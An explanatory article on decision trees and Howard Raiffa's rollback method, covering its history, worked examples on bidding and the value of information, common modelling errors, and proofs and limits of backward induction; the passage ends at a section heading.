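# Averaging out and folding back: Raiffa's rollback method for decision trees

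## Decision trees and how Raiffa came to teach them

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices a person can make and the chance events that may follow, drawn in the order the person meets them. People in business, medicine and government use such trees to plan when a later choice will depend on what they have learned by then. The usual way to solve one, called rollback, is to start at the far end and work back to the present. Howard Raiffa (1924–2016), an American mathematician who taught the method at Harvard, called it averaging out and folding back in his textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968).

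*Decision Trees for Decision-Making* (Magee, 1964), a Harvard Business Review article for managers, opens with a host who expects 75 guests for cocktails on an overcast Saturday. The host can set out the refreshments in the garden or in the house. Magee drew this choice as a square with two branches, which is a decision node. Each branch leads to a circle, a chance node, where the weather determines which of two further branches follows. The tree therefore has four paths, and each ends in a tip that carries that path's payoff. Magee described the payoffs in words as damp guests and ruined refreshments, a very pleasant garden party, a crowded but dry house, and a hot and crowded house with regrets about the garden.

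Suppose the host scores each of the four outcomes from 0 to 100 and puts the chance of rain at 30%. The expected value of each choice is then the sum of its outcomes' scores, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

| Choice | Rain (30%) | No rain (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| House | 70 | 50 | 56 |

The garden wins, and on these scores it goes on winning until the chance of rain passes about 42%.

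In rollback, the analyst works backward from the tips of the tree. The analyst gives each chance node the expected value of its branches. At each decision node, the analyst keeps the branch with the highest value and gives the node that value.

A tree adds little when there is only one choice, and Magee set out the same party example in an ordinary table. Trees become useful when choices follow one another. As the economists Gul and Lantto describe it, the analyst finds the best choice at each of the last decision nodes, replaces each node with the value of its best choice, then solves the smaller tree in the same way.

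### From Columbia to the business school

Raiffa came to decision trees through statistics. As a graduate student at the University of Michigan, he gave seminars on the work of Abraham Wald, who had recast statistics as a theory of making decisions under uncertainty. After Wald died in an air crash in India, Columbia University hired Raiffa to guide Wald's doctoral students. In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, which shares its main title with his 1968 book, Raiffa (2002) recalled that those students knew more about the subject than he did.

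He also had to teach the standard courses on hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and he gradually stopped believing in them. In an interview published in *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), Raiffa dated his change of mind to a 1954 paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff. He concluded from an axiom in that paper that results a sample could have produced, but didn't, should not affect what to do next. He came to think that a decision maker should put probabilities on the unknown facts, by judgment where necessary, and then maximize expected utility (a number for how good an outcome is to that person). By his own account, he became a "closet Bayesian" at Columbia, where his colleagues strongly opposed these ideas. They thought of statistics as a science and did not want personal opinion in it.

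In 1957 Raiffa moved to Harvard, with a post split between a new statistics department and the Business School. He meant to spend most of his time among the statisticians, but the case method and Robert Schlaifer drew him to the Business School. Under the case method, students prepared two or three business problems a day, most of them real and full of uncertainty. The school had asked Schlaifer, a classicist by training with one semester of calculus, to teach statistics when its only statistician retired. Schlaifer had read the standard works, decided that they did not help managers make decisions, and made up his own theory from managers' judgments of probability. Raiffa became his mathematics tutor.

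Raiffa drew game trees in *Games and Decisions* (1957), which he wrote with the psychologist Duncan Luce. The chance nodes in those trees carried objective probabilities that every player knew. At Harvard he adapted the game tree for a single decision maker, who supplied the probabilities. He did this to teach business students, whom he described as "bright but mathematically unsophisticated". He told Fienberg that such audiences could not follow an analysis without a tree. After a while he could not do without one either, and people began calling him "Mr. Decision Tree".

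The tree he drew most often in those years had four moves:

1. The decision maker chooses an experiment, for instance a sample size. Running no experiment is one of the options.
2. Chance determines the result.
3. The decision maker, having seen the result, chooses an act.
4. Chance reveals the truth about whatever was unknown.

Raiffa and his old colleagues, the Columbia statisticians, disagreed about moves 2 and 4. Suppose a buyer can test a batch of parts before accepting it, and a good batch passes the test 90% of the time and a bad batch 20% of the time. The statisticians would have allowed both figures, because each is the chance of a test result given the state of the batch. But in the tree, the test result comes before the state of the batch. The buyer needs the chance that this batch will pass at move 2, and the chance that a batch which has passed is good at move 4. Neither can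 be calculated from the 90% and the 20% alone.

The buyer has to start by judging how likely the batch is to be good. If the buyer puts that chance at 70%, the chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%, as the chance that a batch which passed is good. For a buyer who starts from 30%, the chance of a pass is 41%, and the chance that a batch which passed is good is about 66%. A buyer who refuses to assign a starting probability has no numbers for the two chance nodes and cannot average over them, which is why Raiffa had found little use for decision trees at Columbia.

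Raiffa and Schlaifer also tested how good such judgments were. With their students, they collected probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily, but they were overconfident. Raiffa reported that the ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time.

### Who deserves the credit

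Mathematicians had solved games and multi-stage problems by backward calculation before Raiffa. The method was also part of decision analysis before his 1968 book. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000), first published in 1961, describes two basic modes of analysis. In the extensive form, the analyst works backward from the end of the tree, replacing each part with the highest expected utility available in it. In the normal form, the analyst compares complete plans from the start. The book was a compendium for specialists, and Raiffa guessed that the original edition sold perhaps three hundred copies.

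Magee had a far wider readership. In July 1964, four years before Raiffa's textbook, he presented the decision tree as a recent concept, new to most business people, and called the method for solving it "rollback". His main example was a firm he called Stygian Chemical, which had to build either a large plant for $3 million or a small one for $1.3 million to make a product with a ten-year life. If early demand was high, the firm could expand the small plant after two years for another $2.2 million.

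Magee began with the later choice, whether to expand a small plant if early demand had been high. The firm put the chance that demand would then stay high at 86%. Expansion had an expected value of $2,672,000 after its cost, $160,000 more than not expanding. Magee called the $2,672,000 the "position value" of the later decision and carried it back to the first one, where the large plant came out at $3.6 million and the small plant at $2.4 million, so the firm should build the large plant. He then repeated the calculation, discounting future income at 10% a year. The firm would now do better not to expand a small plant, and the large plant was still the better choice, but by only $290,000.

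The calculation had appeared in print by 1961 and the word by 1964. Raiffa can instead claim credit for changing the game tree so that a single person's judgments could be used at the chance nodes, and for a great deal of teaching.

By the time of his broader 1968 book, Raiffa found the four-move tree too confining. He had supervised Jack Grayson's thesis on oil wildcatters, who drill wells both to make a profit and to find out what is underground. He had also read many cases in which several uncertainties mattered and sampling was impossible. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, describe the book as a detailed and practical introduction to decision trees, subjective probabilities, utility theory and group decisions.

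Its style was also new. Bell (2016), in *The Legacy of Howard Raiffa*, reprinted the opening paragraph, in which Raiffa complained that most people argue about decisions like "passive observers on the sidelines". Raiffa made the reader the decision maker and asked for a choice. His name for the procedure is similarly practical. "Averaging out" refers to the arithmetic at a chance node, and "folding back" refers to working toward the start of the tree, replacing each later part with a single value.

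### How the teaching spread

In the mid-1960s, Schlaifer introduced a required first-year course in managerial economics at the Business School, in which all 800 MBA students worked through cases of decision making under uncertainty. Raiffa admired the effort but told Fienberg that it had come too fast, with too little thought about how to make the material palatable. The students burned one of Schlaifer's books at the end of the semester.

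Raiffa then helped design Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, where decision analysis became part of the core curriculum for the master's in public policy. The required statistics course there began with a Bayesian slant and later lost it. Raiffa attributed this to new professors teaching what they had learned as students.

A second school developed at Stanford around the engineer Ronald Howard. According to Smith and von Winterfeldt, Howard first used the term "decision analysis" in a 1966 paper. Raiffa had been teaching a course under that title since 1964 and learned only much later that Howard had chosen the term independently. With James Matheson, Howard also founded a consulting group at the Stanford Research Institute, whose members later started several firms. His later textbook with Ali Abbas, *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (2016), grew out of courses they had taught to thousands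 of people, and its first seventeen chapters require little mathematics. Raiffa had also taught people with little mathematical training in the 1950s.

William Schwartz, a chief of medicine in New England, was enthusiastic about using decision trees in medicine. He made his rounds with a hand calculator and half a dozen students, and practically drew a tree at the bedside and worked backward through it. Raiffa thought this was too ambitious. He wanted specialists to work out the trees in advance and print them in the appendixes of reference books. In 1970 he thought he had the stronger case, but by 2002 he conceded that small, fast computers had proved Schwartz right. By 1977, US defense analysts also had a handbook that taught them to fold back decision trees, under the name "decision diagrams."

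Courses still teach the two rules almost unchanged. *Decision Trees*, a set of anonymous, undated course notes online, calls them the "folding-back (rollback) algorithm" and applies them to a choice between a big plant and a small one, with a 60% chance of high demand. Magee's marketing department had used the same probability. Raiffa took his tree from game theory, where "folding back" is now also the term for how one player plans when that player's beliefs about what the others will do are given.

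Decision trees are now taught alongside other methods. *Handbook of Decision Analysis* (Parnell, Bresnick and colleagues, 2025) covers them in the same chapter as influence diagrams and Monte Carlo simulation. An influence diagram has one node for each decision, each uncertainty and the final value, with arrows showing which nodes bear on which others. With ten uncertainties of three outcomes each, a tree has 59,049 endpoints for every initial option, while the diagram stays small. The analyst can solve the diagram with software or convert it into a tree. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, repeats this thousands of times and tallies the results.

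In the handbook's foreword, a son of the statistician L. J. Savage reports that the field has been moving from trees toward simulation, now that an ordinary spreadsheet can run tens of thousands of trials in an instant, though he thinks both matter. Trees keep an advantage when there are later decisions to make, because a plain simulation runs forward and the later choices must be fixed before it starts. Parnell and colleagues therefore treat later decisions and the number of uncertainties as two of the factors in choosing between the methods.

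Phillips (2025), drawing on more than fifty years of practice, confirms in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that many analysts still build trees. In one of his early cases, the board of a British manufacturer had spent eleven months rejecting any redesign of its best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user. Phillips drew a tree with 20 paths for a new design and 30 for the old one, and rolled it back on a portable computer. The new design came out ahead. Board members disputed some of the probabilities and financial figures, so Phillips tried their numbers. The old design came out ahead only if three changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new product at that meeting.

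Phillips later came to think that an analyst should often start with the client's objectives and work from those to possible courses of action. In their 2025 handbook, Parnell and colleagues take a similar approach, covering how to frame the problem, set objectives and design alternatives well before they reach the tree.

Raiffa had reached much the same view of his own 1968 book, writing in 2002 that he had "completely missed the boat". He had been so absorbed in the mathematics that he gave little attention to how people find the problem worth analyzing, say what they want, and come up with options. Rollback doesn't help with any of this, because it compares only the branches that someone has drawn. If a host never thinks of renting a tent, rollback can find the better of the two plans on the tree, but it can't consider the tent. Raiffa tried to fill the gap with *Smart Choices*, a book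 for the general public that he wrote with his former students John Hammond and Ralph Keeney. He described it as what should have been in *Decision Analysis* but was not.

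## How to roll back a tree, step by step

An analyst can start on a tree once someone has settled which options to compare. The arithmetic that comes later is routine, but *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977), a guide for US defense staff, called laying out the problem the most important step and perhaps the hardest.

1. Draw a square for the first choice, with a branch for each option. Follow each branch to the next choice or event, and carry on until nothing that matters is left to happen.
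2. Place each choice at the moment when the decision maker commits to it, and each event at the moment when the decision maker learns of it.
3. Write the total payoff of each path at its tip.
4. On each branch that leaves a circle, write the probability of that event, given everything earlier on the path. The probabilities at each circle must add up to 1.
5. Starting nearest the tips, average at each circle, keep the best branch at each square and strike out the others.
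6. Continue to the first square, then read forward along the surviving branches to find the first move and every later choice that might come up.

The order of events in step 2 depends on what the decision maker knows at each point. The condition of the buyer's batch of parts, for example, goes after the decision to accept it, because the buyer decides without knowing the condition. A forced step gets no square, because there is nothing to decide. In *Introduction to Decision Trees*, an undated textbook chapter, a research firm can try a cheap electronic design, but if that fails it must build a mechanical one for $120,000. The $120,000 is therefore a cost on the failure branch.

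If the payoffs are amounts to minimize, such as costs, the analyst keeps the lowest value at each square. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) cites Raiffa's 1968 book for a tree of this kind, in which the amount to minimize is the number of questions an interviewer still has to ask.

### Two contracts

Barclay and colleagues work through the case of a defense firm that can bid on contract A and later on contract B. Each bid costs $10,000. Contract A would bring in $50,000, and the firm has a 50% chance of winning it. Contract B would also bring in $50,000, but only $20,000 if the firm has already won A, because doing both jobs would stretch its capacity. The firm puts its chance of winning B at 40% if it has won A, 70% if it has lost A, and 60% if it never bid on A.

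The tree has nine tips. All figures from here on are in thousands of dollars.

| Contract A | Contract B | Payments | Payoff at the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid, win | Bid, win | −10 + 50 − 10 + 20 | 50 |
| Bid, win | Bid, lose | −10 + 50 − 10 | 30 |
| Bid, win | No bid | −10 + 50 | 40 |
| Bid, lose | Bid, win | −10 − 10 + 50 | 30 |
| Bid, lose | Bid, lose | −10 − 10 | −20 |
| Bid, lose | No bid | −10 | −10 |
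| No bid | Bid, win | −10 + 50 | 40 |
| No bid | Bid, lose | −10 | −10 |
| No bid | No bid | 0 | 0 |

If the firm has won A, bidding on B is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 and not bidding is worth 40, so the analyst strikes out the bid and writes 40 at the square. If the firm has lost A, bidding on B is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × (−20) = 15 and not bidding is worth −10, so the analyst writes 15. If the firm never bid on A, bidding on B is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−10) = 20 and not bidding is worth 0, so the analyst writes 20.

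That leaves one circle, the result of the bid on A. Its value is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5. Skipping A is worth 20, so the firm should bid on A, and then bid on B only if it loses A.

The firm should stop after a win, because a bid on B would cost 10 and bring in only 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average. After a loss, it should bid on B, because the same 10 would bring in 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average. The 10 already spent on A doesn't affect either choice, since it is gone whatever the firm does next.

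The problem is small enough to check by listing every strategy.

| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Bid on A, then on B whatever happens | 26.5 |
| Bid on A, then on B only after losing A | 27.5 |
| Bid on A, then on B only after winning A | 14 |
| Bid on A, never on B | 15 |
| Skip A, bid on B | 20 |
| Skip both | 0 |

The best strategy on the list is the one that rollback found, as it must be for anyone who maximizes expected value.

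Barclay and colleagues also draw the tree for two possible government rules. If the winner of A had to bid on B, the square after a win would disappear, the value at that point would drop from 40 to 38, and bidding on A would be worth 26.5. A rule barring the winner of A from bidding on B would leave bidding on A worth 27.5, because the firm had already rejected that option.

The firm will never receive 27.5. Under the best strategy, it has a 50% chance of making 40, a 35% chance of making 30 and a 15% chance of losing 20. If it skipped A and bid on B, it would have a 60% chance of making 40 and a 40% chance of losing 10. The best strategy is less likely to lose money, but its possible loss is twice as large.

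### Paying for information

Buying information is also a choice, and it goes on the tree before the choice that the information might affect. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, give the example of someone going for a walk in the Lake District tomorrow. The chance of rain is 50%. With a waterproof, the walk has a utility of 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without one, it has a utility of 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. Both options have an expected utility of 12.5, so the walker has no reason to prefer either.

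The walker can also buy a newspaper first and read the forecast. As with the batch of parts, we have to convert the probability of each forecast given the weather into the probability of the weather given each forecast. Suppose this forecaster predicts rain before 84% of wet days and 36% of dry ones. The chance of a rain forecast is then 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rain is 0.42 / 0.6 = 70% after a rain forecast and 0.08 / 0.4 = 20% after a dry one. Huntley and Troffaes use these figures.

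These values leave out the price of the newspaper. After a rain forecast, taking the waterproof is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5, and leaving it behind is worth 9.5. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 14 and leaving it is worth 17. A walker who follows the forecast can expect 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7. That is 1.2 more than without the forecast, so the newspaper is worth buying if it costs less than 1.2 on the same scale.

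The forecast adds that 1.2 only because it can change what the walker does. A walker who would take the waterproof after either forecast should pay nothing for the newspaper. A perfect forecast would let the walker take the waterproof only on wet days, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, so no forecast can be worth more than 2.5.

Free information never lowers expected utility, because the decision maker can always ignore it. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022) puts the result more strongly: if a free experiment might change the decision, it is strictly better to wait for it. The mathematics is short. Write v(a, s) for the value of act a when the facts turn out to be s, and p(s) for the probability of s. Someone who must act without knowing s gets the best of the averages, and someone who learns s first gets the average of the bests, which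 is at least as large:

max over a of Σ p(s) v(a, s) ≤ Σ p(s) [max over a of v(a, s)]

Doss-Gollin (2026) notes in *Value of Imperfect Information* that the nodes on the tree are in the same order as "max" and "Σ" in the formula.

Barclay and colleagues also give an example in which information costs money. A US commander may have to evacuate American civilians from Cyprus alone, or from Cyprus, Greece and Turkey. He has to choose a high, medium or low state of readiness, and he can step up intelligence collection first. With the current level of collection, his expected cost is $12.26 million. The most intensive effort would save him about $100,000 but cost nearly $1.5 million. Even perfect information would save him only $2.16 million. Analysts often calculate the value of perfect information first, because it takes much less arithmetic and they can reject any real source that costs more.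 Hendrix (2019), in *Value of Information*, passes on an engineering rule of thumb, which is to run a test if perfect information would be worth more than twice what the test costs.

*An Introduction to Inference*, a set of university course notes, gives a version of Raiffa's urn problem in which 80% of the urns hold four red balls and six of another color, and 20% hold nine red balls and one other. A player pays to draw two balls from one urn and then guesses its type. After the fee, a guess of the common type pays $28 if right and loses $32 if wrong, while a guess of the rare type pays $88 if right and loses $17 if wrong. If both balls are red, the chance of the common type falls to 40%, so the player should guess the rare type, for an expected $46. After any other draw, the player should guess the common type, for an expected $22.86 with one red ball and a certain $28 with none. Averaging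 over the three possible draws gives an expected $30.40.

The notes do not give the fee. Hendrix uses a gamble with the same 80–20 odds but with each payoff $12 higher. The best bet in that gamble without any test is worth $28. If Raiffa's player paid $12 for the two draws, buying them was better than betting without them by only $2.40.

### Attitude to risk

The steps so far assume a decision maker who cares only about expected value. Barclay and colleagues describe a game that costs $20 to enter, in which a player wins $100 on heads and loses another $50 on tails. The values at the tips of the tree are therefore +$80 and −$70, and the expected value of playing is $5. Such a person would play, but many people would pay to avoid the gamble. If a player would pay up to $7 to avoid it, its certainty equivalent is −$7. That is worse than the $0 for staying out, so the player should refuse.

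Rollback works the same way if certainty equivalents replace the averages at the circles. A cautious contractor might value the three late gambles on B at 35, 13 and 18, rather than at their expected values of 38, 15 and 20. The bid on A then becomes an even chance of 40 or 13. If the contractor values that chance at 25, bidding on A is still better than skipping it, which is worth 18.

This takes a fresh judgment at every circle, which is too much work on a large tree. The alternative is to measure the decision maker's attitude to risk once, as a utility curve, and put utilities at the tips. Barclay and colleagues give the contractor's worst payoff, −20, a utility of 0 and the best, 50, a utility of 100. They look for the sure amount that the contractor finds exactly as good as a 66% chance of 50 and a 34% chance of −20. The answer is 0, although the gamble has an expected value of 26.2,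 so a payoff of 0 has a utility of 66. Similar questions give utilities of 50 for −10, 90 for 30 and 95 for 40.

Rolling back these numbers gives the same strategy. After winning A, not bidding on B scores 95, compared with 94 for bidding. After losing A, bidding on B scores 63, compared with 50 for not bidding. Bidding on A scores 79, compared with 77 for skipping it. This last difference is small, and Barclay and colleagues note that a slightly more cautious contractor would skip A.

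Averaging utilities works, even though averaging dollars was the problem, because a utility of 66 means "as good as a 66% chance of the best payoff, with the worst payoff otherwise". If every tip is replaced with the matching gamble, bidding on A becomes a 79% chance of making 50, with a 21% chance of losing 20. Skipping A becomes the same gamble with only a 77% chance of making 50, so anyone would choose to bid. The argument assumes that the contractor will accept such a swap anywhere in the tree.

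An analyst has to assign utilities to the monetary totals at the tips. Payments can be written on separate branches and added up along the path, but utilities don't add up this way. The contractor's first loss of 10 lowers its utility from 66 to 50, a drop of 16, and the next loss of 10 lowers it from 50 to 0. An analyst who put a utility on each lost bid separately would count the drop of 16 twice, for a total of 32, when losing both bids lowers the contractor's utility by 66.

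### Common errors

The most serious mistake is probably to draw an event before a decision that has to be made without knowing its outcome. In Doss-Gollin's example, carrying an umbrella costs $5, getting caught in the rain without one costs $50, and the chance of rain is 30%. The best choice is to carry the umbrella, at a cost of $5. If the analyst draws the weather first, the expected cost falls to $1.50, because the decision maker now carries an umbrella only on days when it is going to rain. A result that looks too good is a warning sign, but a surer check is to ask at each square whether the decision maker would know everything on the path that leads to it.

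People often enter conditional probabilities the wrong way round, because experts find them easier to judge that way. Barclay and colleagues' intelligence expert could more easily estimate the chance of a given report before an evacuation than the chance of an evacuation after a given report. Suppose the walker writes the forecaster's 84% and 36% on the branches for rain and no rain after a rain forecast. They add up to 120%, which reveals the mistake. If the walker instead writes 84% and fills in 16% for the other branch, the total is 100%, so a different check is needed. The chances of rain after each forecast, weighted by the chance of that forecast, must average out to the original chance of rain. With the correct probabilities, 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is the original chance.

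A related mistake is to keep using the old probability after learning new information. In lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a hypothetical student accepts that John has a 49.5% chance of winning a contest but can't see why the probability is 100% further along the tree. It is 100% there because a source who always tells the truth has already told the bettor that John will win.

Subtracting the same cost twice is a hard mistake to spot because every number on the tree looks reasonable. In *The Multistage Decision Model*, Apostolakis (2007) considers a manufacturer who can keep an old product, which earns $150,000, or launch a new one with an expected value of $120,000. A market survey costs $20,000. Apostolakis subtracts the $20,000 from every tip that follows the survey and finds that buying it is worth about $161,000, so the manufacturer should buy it. Subtracting the $20,000 again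 at the start of the tree would reduce that value to about $141,000, less than the old product earns, and the manufacturer would wrongly turn the survey down. Each cost should be subtracted only once, either on its branch or in the totals at the tips.

People also make the mistake of putting probabilities on their own later choices. A walker who is unsure about tomorrow might give taking the waterproof a 50% chance after either forecast. The value is then 10.5 after a rain forecast and 15.5 after a dry one, which average out to 12.5, the same as having no forecast. It is a good sign of this mistake when information that ought to be useful comes out worth nothing. The walker should put in the better choice after each forecast, since the walker will be the one making it. If a companion is going to pack the bag, the walker doesn't control the choice and should draw it as a circle with probabilities.

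## Why working backward finds the best plan, and when it fails

Rollback and the full list of strategies gave the defense firm the same plan. They always do for a person who maximizes expected utility, and the proof is short. V denotes the value the analyst assigns to a point on the tree.

- At a tip, V is the utility of the payoff.
- At a chance node, V = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + …, where V₁, V₂ and so on are the values at the ends of the branches, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the branches' probabilities.
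- At a decision node, V is the largest of V₁, V₂ and so on.

These rules are recursive, since each value depends on the values one step later. We want to show that V at any point equals the expected utility of the best strategy from there on. This is true at a tip, where there is nothing left to choose. Now take an earlier point, and suppose the claim is true at the next point along each of its branches.

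If the point is a chance node, a strategy consists of a smaller strategy for each branch, and the decision maker can choose each one independently. The strategy's expected utility is the average of the smaller strategies' expected utilities, weighted by the branch probabilities. Probabilities are never negative, so improving the smaller strategy on one branch can't lower the average. Choosing the best smaller strategy on every branch therefore gives the highest expected utility, which is V.

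At a decision node, a strategy consists of one branch and a plan for what follows it. The best strategy takes the branch whose best plan has the highest expected utility, and that utility is again V. The result therefore holds one step earlier, and repeating the argument extends it to the start of the tree.

Huntley and Troffaes add the condition that no branch has a probability of zero. A bad choice on a zero-probability branch doesn't lower a plan's average, so a plan that includes it can tie for first when strategies are listed and ranked. Rollback would still rule out that choice.

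Rollback also saves work. With n two-way decisions on every path, there are at least 2ⁿ strategies, and far more if chance events come between the decisions, because a strategy must include a choice for each possible outcome. If a two-way chance event follows every decision, three decisions give 128 strategies and five give about 2.1 billion. Rollback visits each node once, for a total of 63 nodes with three decisions and 1,023 with five.

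### Backward induction before and beyond decision trees

Rollback is one form of backward induction. An early example is a lottery problem that the mathematician Arthur Cayley posed in 1875. A player who knows the value of every ticket draws one, and can either keep it or discard it and draw again from the rest, up to a fixed number of draws.

Suppose the tickets are worth £1, £2, £3 and £4 and the player has two draws. The player must keep whatever comes up on the second draw, so we start there. The player can expect £3 from the second draw after discarding the £1 ticket, £2.67 after discarding the £2 ticket, and £2.33 after discarding the £3 ticket. The player should therefore discard the £1 or £2 ticket and keep the £3 or £4 ticket, for an expected £3.17. With three draws, the player should discard even the £3 ticket the first time, because two more draws from the remaining tickets are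 worth an expected £3.17.

Statisticians studied the same kind of problem in the 1940s, when Wald analyzed inspections in which items are tested one at a time. After each test, the inspector can accept the batch, reject it or pay for another test. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved such problems in 1949 by setting a maximum number of tests and working backward from the last one.

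In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman turned the idea into a general method, dynamic programming. It saves further work when different histories lead to the same situation. Suppose a shop decides each week whether to reorder, and demand is then either high or low. A tree for ten weeks has more than a million tips. But if only the week and the number of items in stock matter for the future, and the stock can take 100 values, there are about 1,000 situations to solve.

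Game theorists use backward induction too. Textbooks often trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, although Zermelo's proof used a different method. In 1965 Reinhard Selten used the idea to rule out empty threats. He required the players' strategies to be in equilibrium in every part of the game that is itself a game, meaning that no player could gain in any such part by being the only one to change strategy.

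Suppose a firm is thinking of entering a monopolist's market. If it enters and the monopolist shares the market, each earns $2 million. If the monopolist starts a price war, each loses $1 million. On a decision tree, the firm would estimate the probability of a price war and enter if it was below two-thirds. In a game, the firm predicts the monopolist's move from the monopolist's own payoffs. Once the firm has entered, a rational monopolist would rather earn $2 million than lose $1 million, so the firm should ignore the threat of a price war and enter.

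This prediction is only as good as the firm's knowledge of the monopolist's payoffs and its belief that the monopolist is rational. In longer games, each player must also have beliefs about what the others believe. The ultimatum game shows how such a prediction can fail. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the proposer could offer almost nothing. But the economist Colin Camerer reports that people refuse offers below 20% about half the time. A proposer who offers 19% and faces a 50% chance of refusal can expect 40.5% of the money, less than the 50% from an even split that the other player is sure to accept. Here the proposer would do better to draw the other player's reply as a chance node.

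### What rollback requires of preferences

The proof above relied on averaging utilities. An analyst can instead put a certainty equivalent at each circle, but some ways of judging certainty equivalents give inconsistent results.

In *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Sarin and Wakker (1994) consider an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on the weather and the size of the crowd. The vendor makes no decision after learning one and before learning the other, so the analyst can draw either first. Suppose weather and crowd size are independent, each with even odds, and the profits are as follows.

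| | Big crowd | Small crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | $100 | $20 |
| Cold | $60 | $60 |

Suppose also that the vendor is cautious and, at any even-odds circle, gives the worse outcome a weight of three-quarters and the better one a weight of one-quarter. If the analyst draws the weather first, warm weather is worth $40, cold weather is worth $60, and the gamble is worth $45. If the analyst draws the crowd first, a big crowd is worth $70, a small one is worth $30, and the gamble is worth $40. The vendor would therefore reject a sure offer of $42 under the first drawing but accept it under the second.

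Sarin and Wakker prove that the only way to avoid this in general is to satisfy independence. They call a group of events separable if a preference between options that differ only in those events does not depend on what the options pay elsewhere. The proof has four steps:

1. Fold back the tree with the weather first. The analyst values the warm circle without looking at the cold one, so the two warm events are separable, and so are the two cold ones.
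2. Fold back the tree with the crowd first. By the same reasoning, the two big-crowd events are separable, and so are the two small-crowd ones.
3. Both trees are equivalent to a single circle with four branches, so all these conditions apply to the same preferences.
4. "Warm" and "big crowd" overlap in one event, warm weather with a big crowd. By a 1968 theorem of the economist W. M. Gorman, when separable groups overlap like this, the smaller groups they cut each other into are separable too. Every group of the four events is then separable, which is independence.

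The argument doesn't require known probabilities, only a few background conditions, such as that preferences are complete and more profit is always better. It doesn't quite establish expected utility, because the vendor could still value money differently in warm and cold weather. Expected utility follows if the probabilities are known and the vendor accepts swaps between all events.

Earlier proofs assumed more. LaValle and Wapman (1986), in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!*, compared a tree with its normal form, which multiplies the probabilities along each path. They found that rolling back the tree agrees with the normal form only under independence. Hazen (1987), in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, replied that most analyses of the tree itself are proper without independence, and that the mistake is to convert the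 tree to normal form. The cautious vendor shows a problem with Hazen's position. The vendor can fold back without contradiction by always drawing the weather first, but then needs a reason why that order is the right one. Sarin and Wakker accept that the order might affect how people in a psychology experiment see a gamble, but they argue that in decision analysis it is the analyst's arbitrary choice and should make no difference.

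Peter Hammond reached a similar result in 1988 from a principle he called consequentialism, that only consequences should matter to a choice. A person should choose the same gambles from any two trees that offer the same set of gambles. Hammond also required people to choose at any node as they would if the tree began there. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, illustrate this second requirement with someone who plans to turn down scones and later choose ice cream over cake. Offered only cake and ice cream, that person should still choose ice cream. Huntley and Troffaes prove that the requirement is sufficient but not necessary for backward induction. Backward induction can also work for people who cannot rank every pair of options, as some rules for sets of probabilities allow.

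### Choices that violate independence

Many people's choices violate independence. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. They then divided both chances of winning by four. In a third problem, they put the original choice inside a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage, and had to say before the game began which prize they would take if they reached the second.

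| Problem | Chose 3,000 | Chose 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% |
| Two-stage game: a 25% chance of reaching the choice in the top row | 78% | 22% |

No utility function fits the majority choices in the first two problems. Let the utility of zero pounds be 0. Choosing the sure 3,000 means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second problem. More than half of the respondents violated expected utility across the two problems.

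The two-stage game gives a player the same final chances as the second problem. Yet 78% of the 141 people who answered it chose 3,000, much as in the first problem. They seem to have ignored the first stage and judged the later choice alone, as one does in rollback. For someone with the majority preferences, rollback therefore leads to choosing 3,000, while normal-form analysis of the same game leads to choosing 4,000.

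Such preferences can also leave a person worse off. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, describe a tree in which a player first chooses between stopping and going on. Stopping gives a 25% chance of £31, and £1 otherwise. Going on gives a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50. Suppose the player would take the £30 at the second choice, but at the start prefers the plan of going on and then gambling, which gives a 20% chance of £50 overall, to any other.

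A naive player goes on, planning to try for the £50, but takes the £30 if the second choice comes up. This gives a 25% chance of £30 and nothing otherwise, £1 worse in every case than the option the player turned down. A sophisticated player foresees the change of mind and takes the £31 gamble at the start. A resolute player goes on and sticks to the plan to try for the £50.

### Sticking to the original plan

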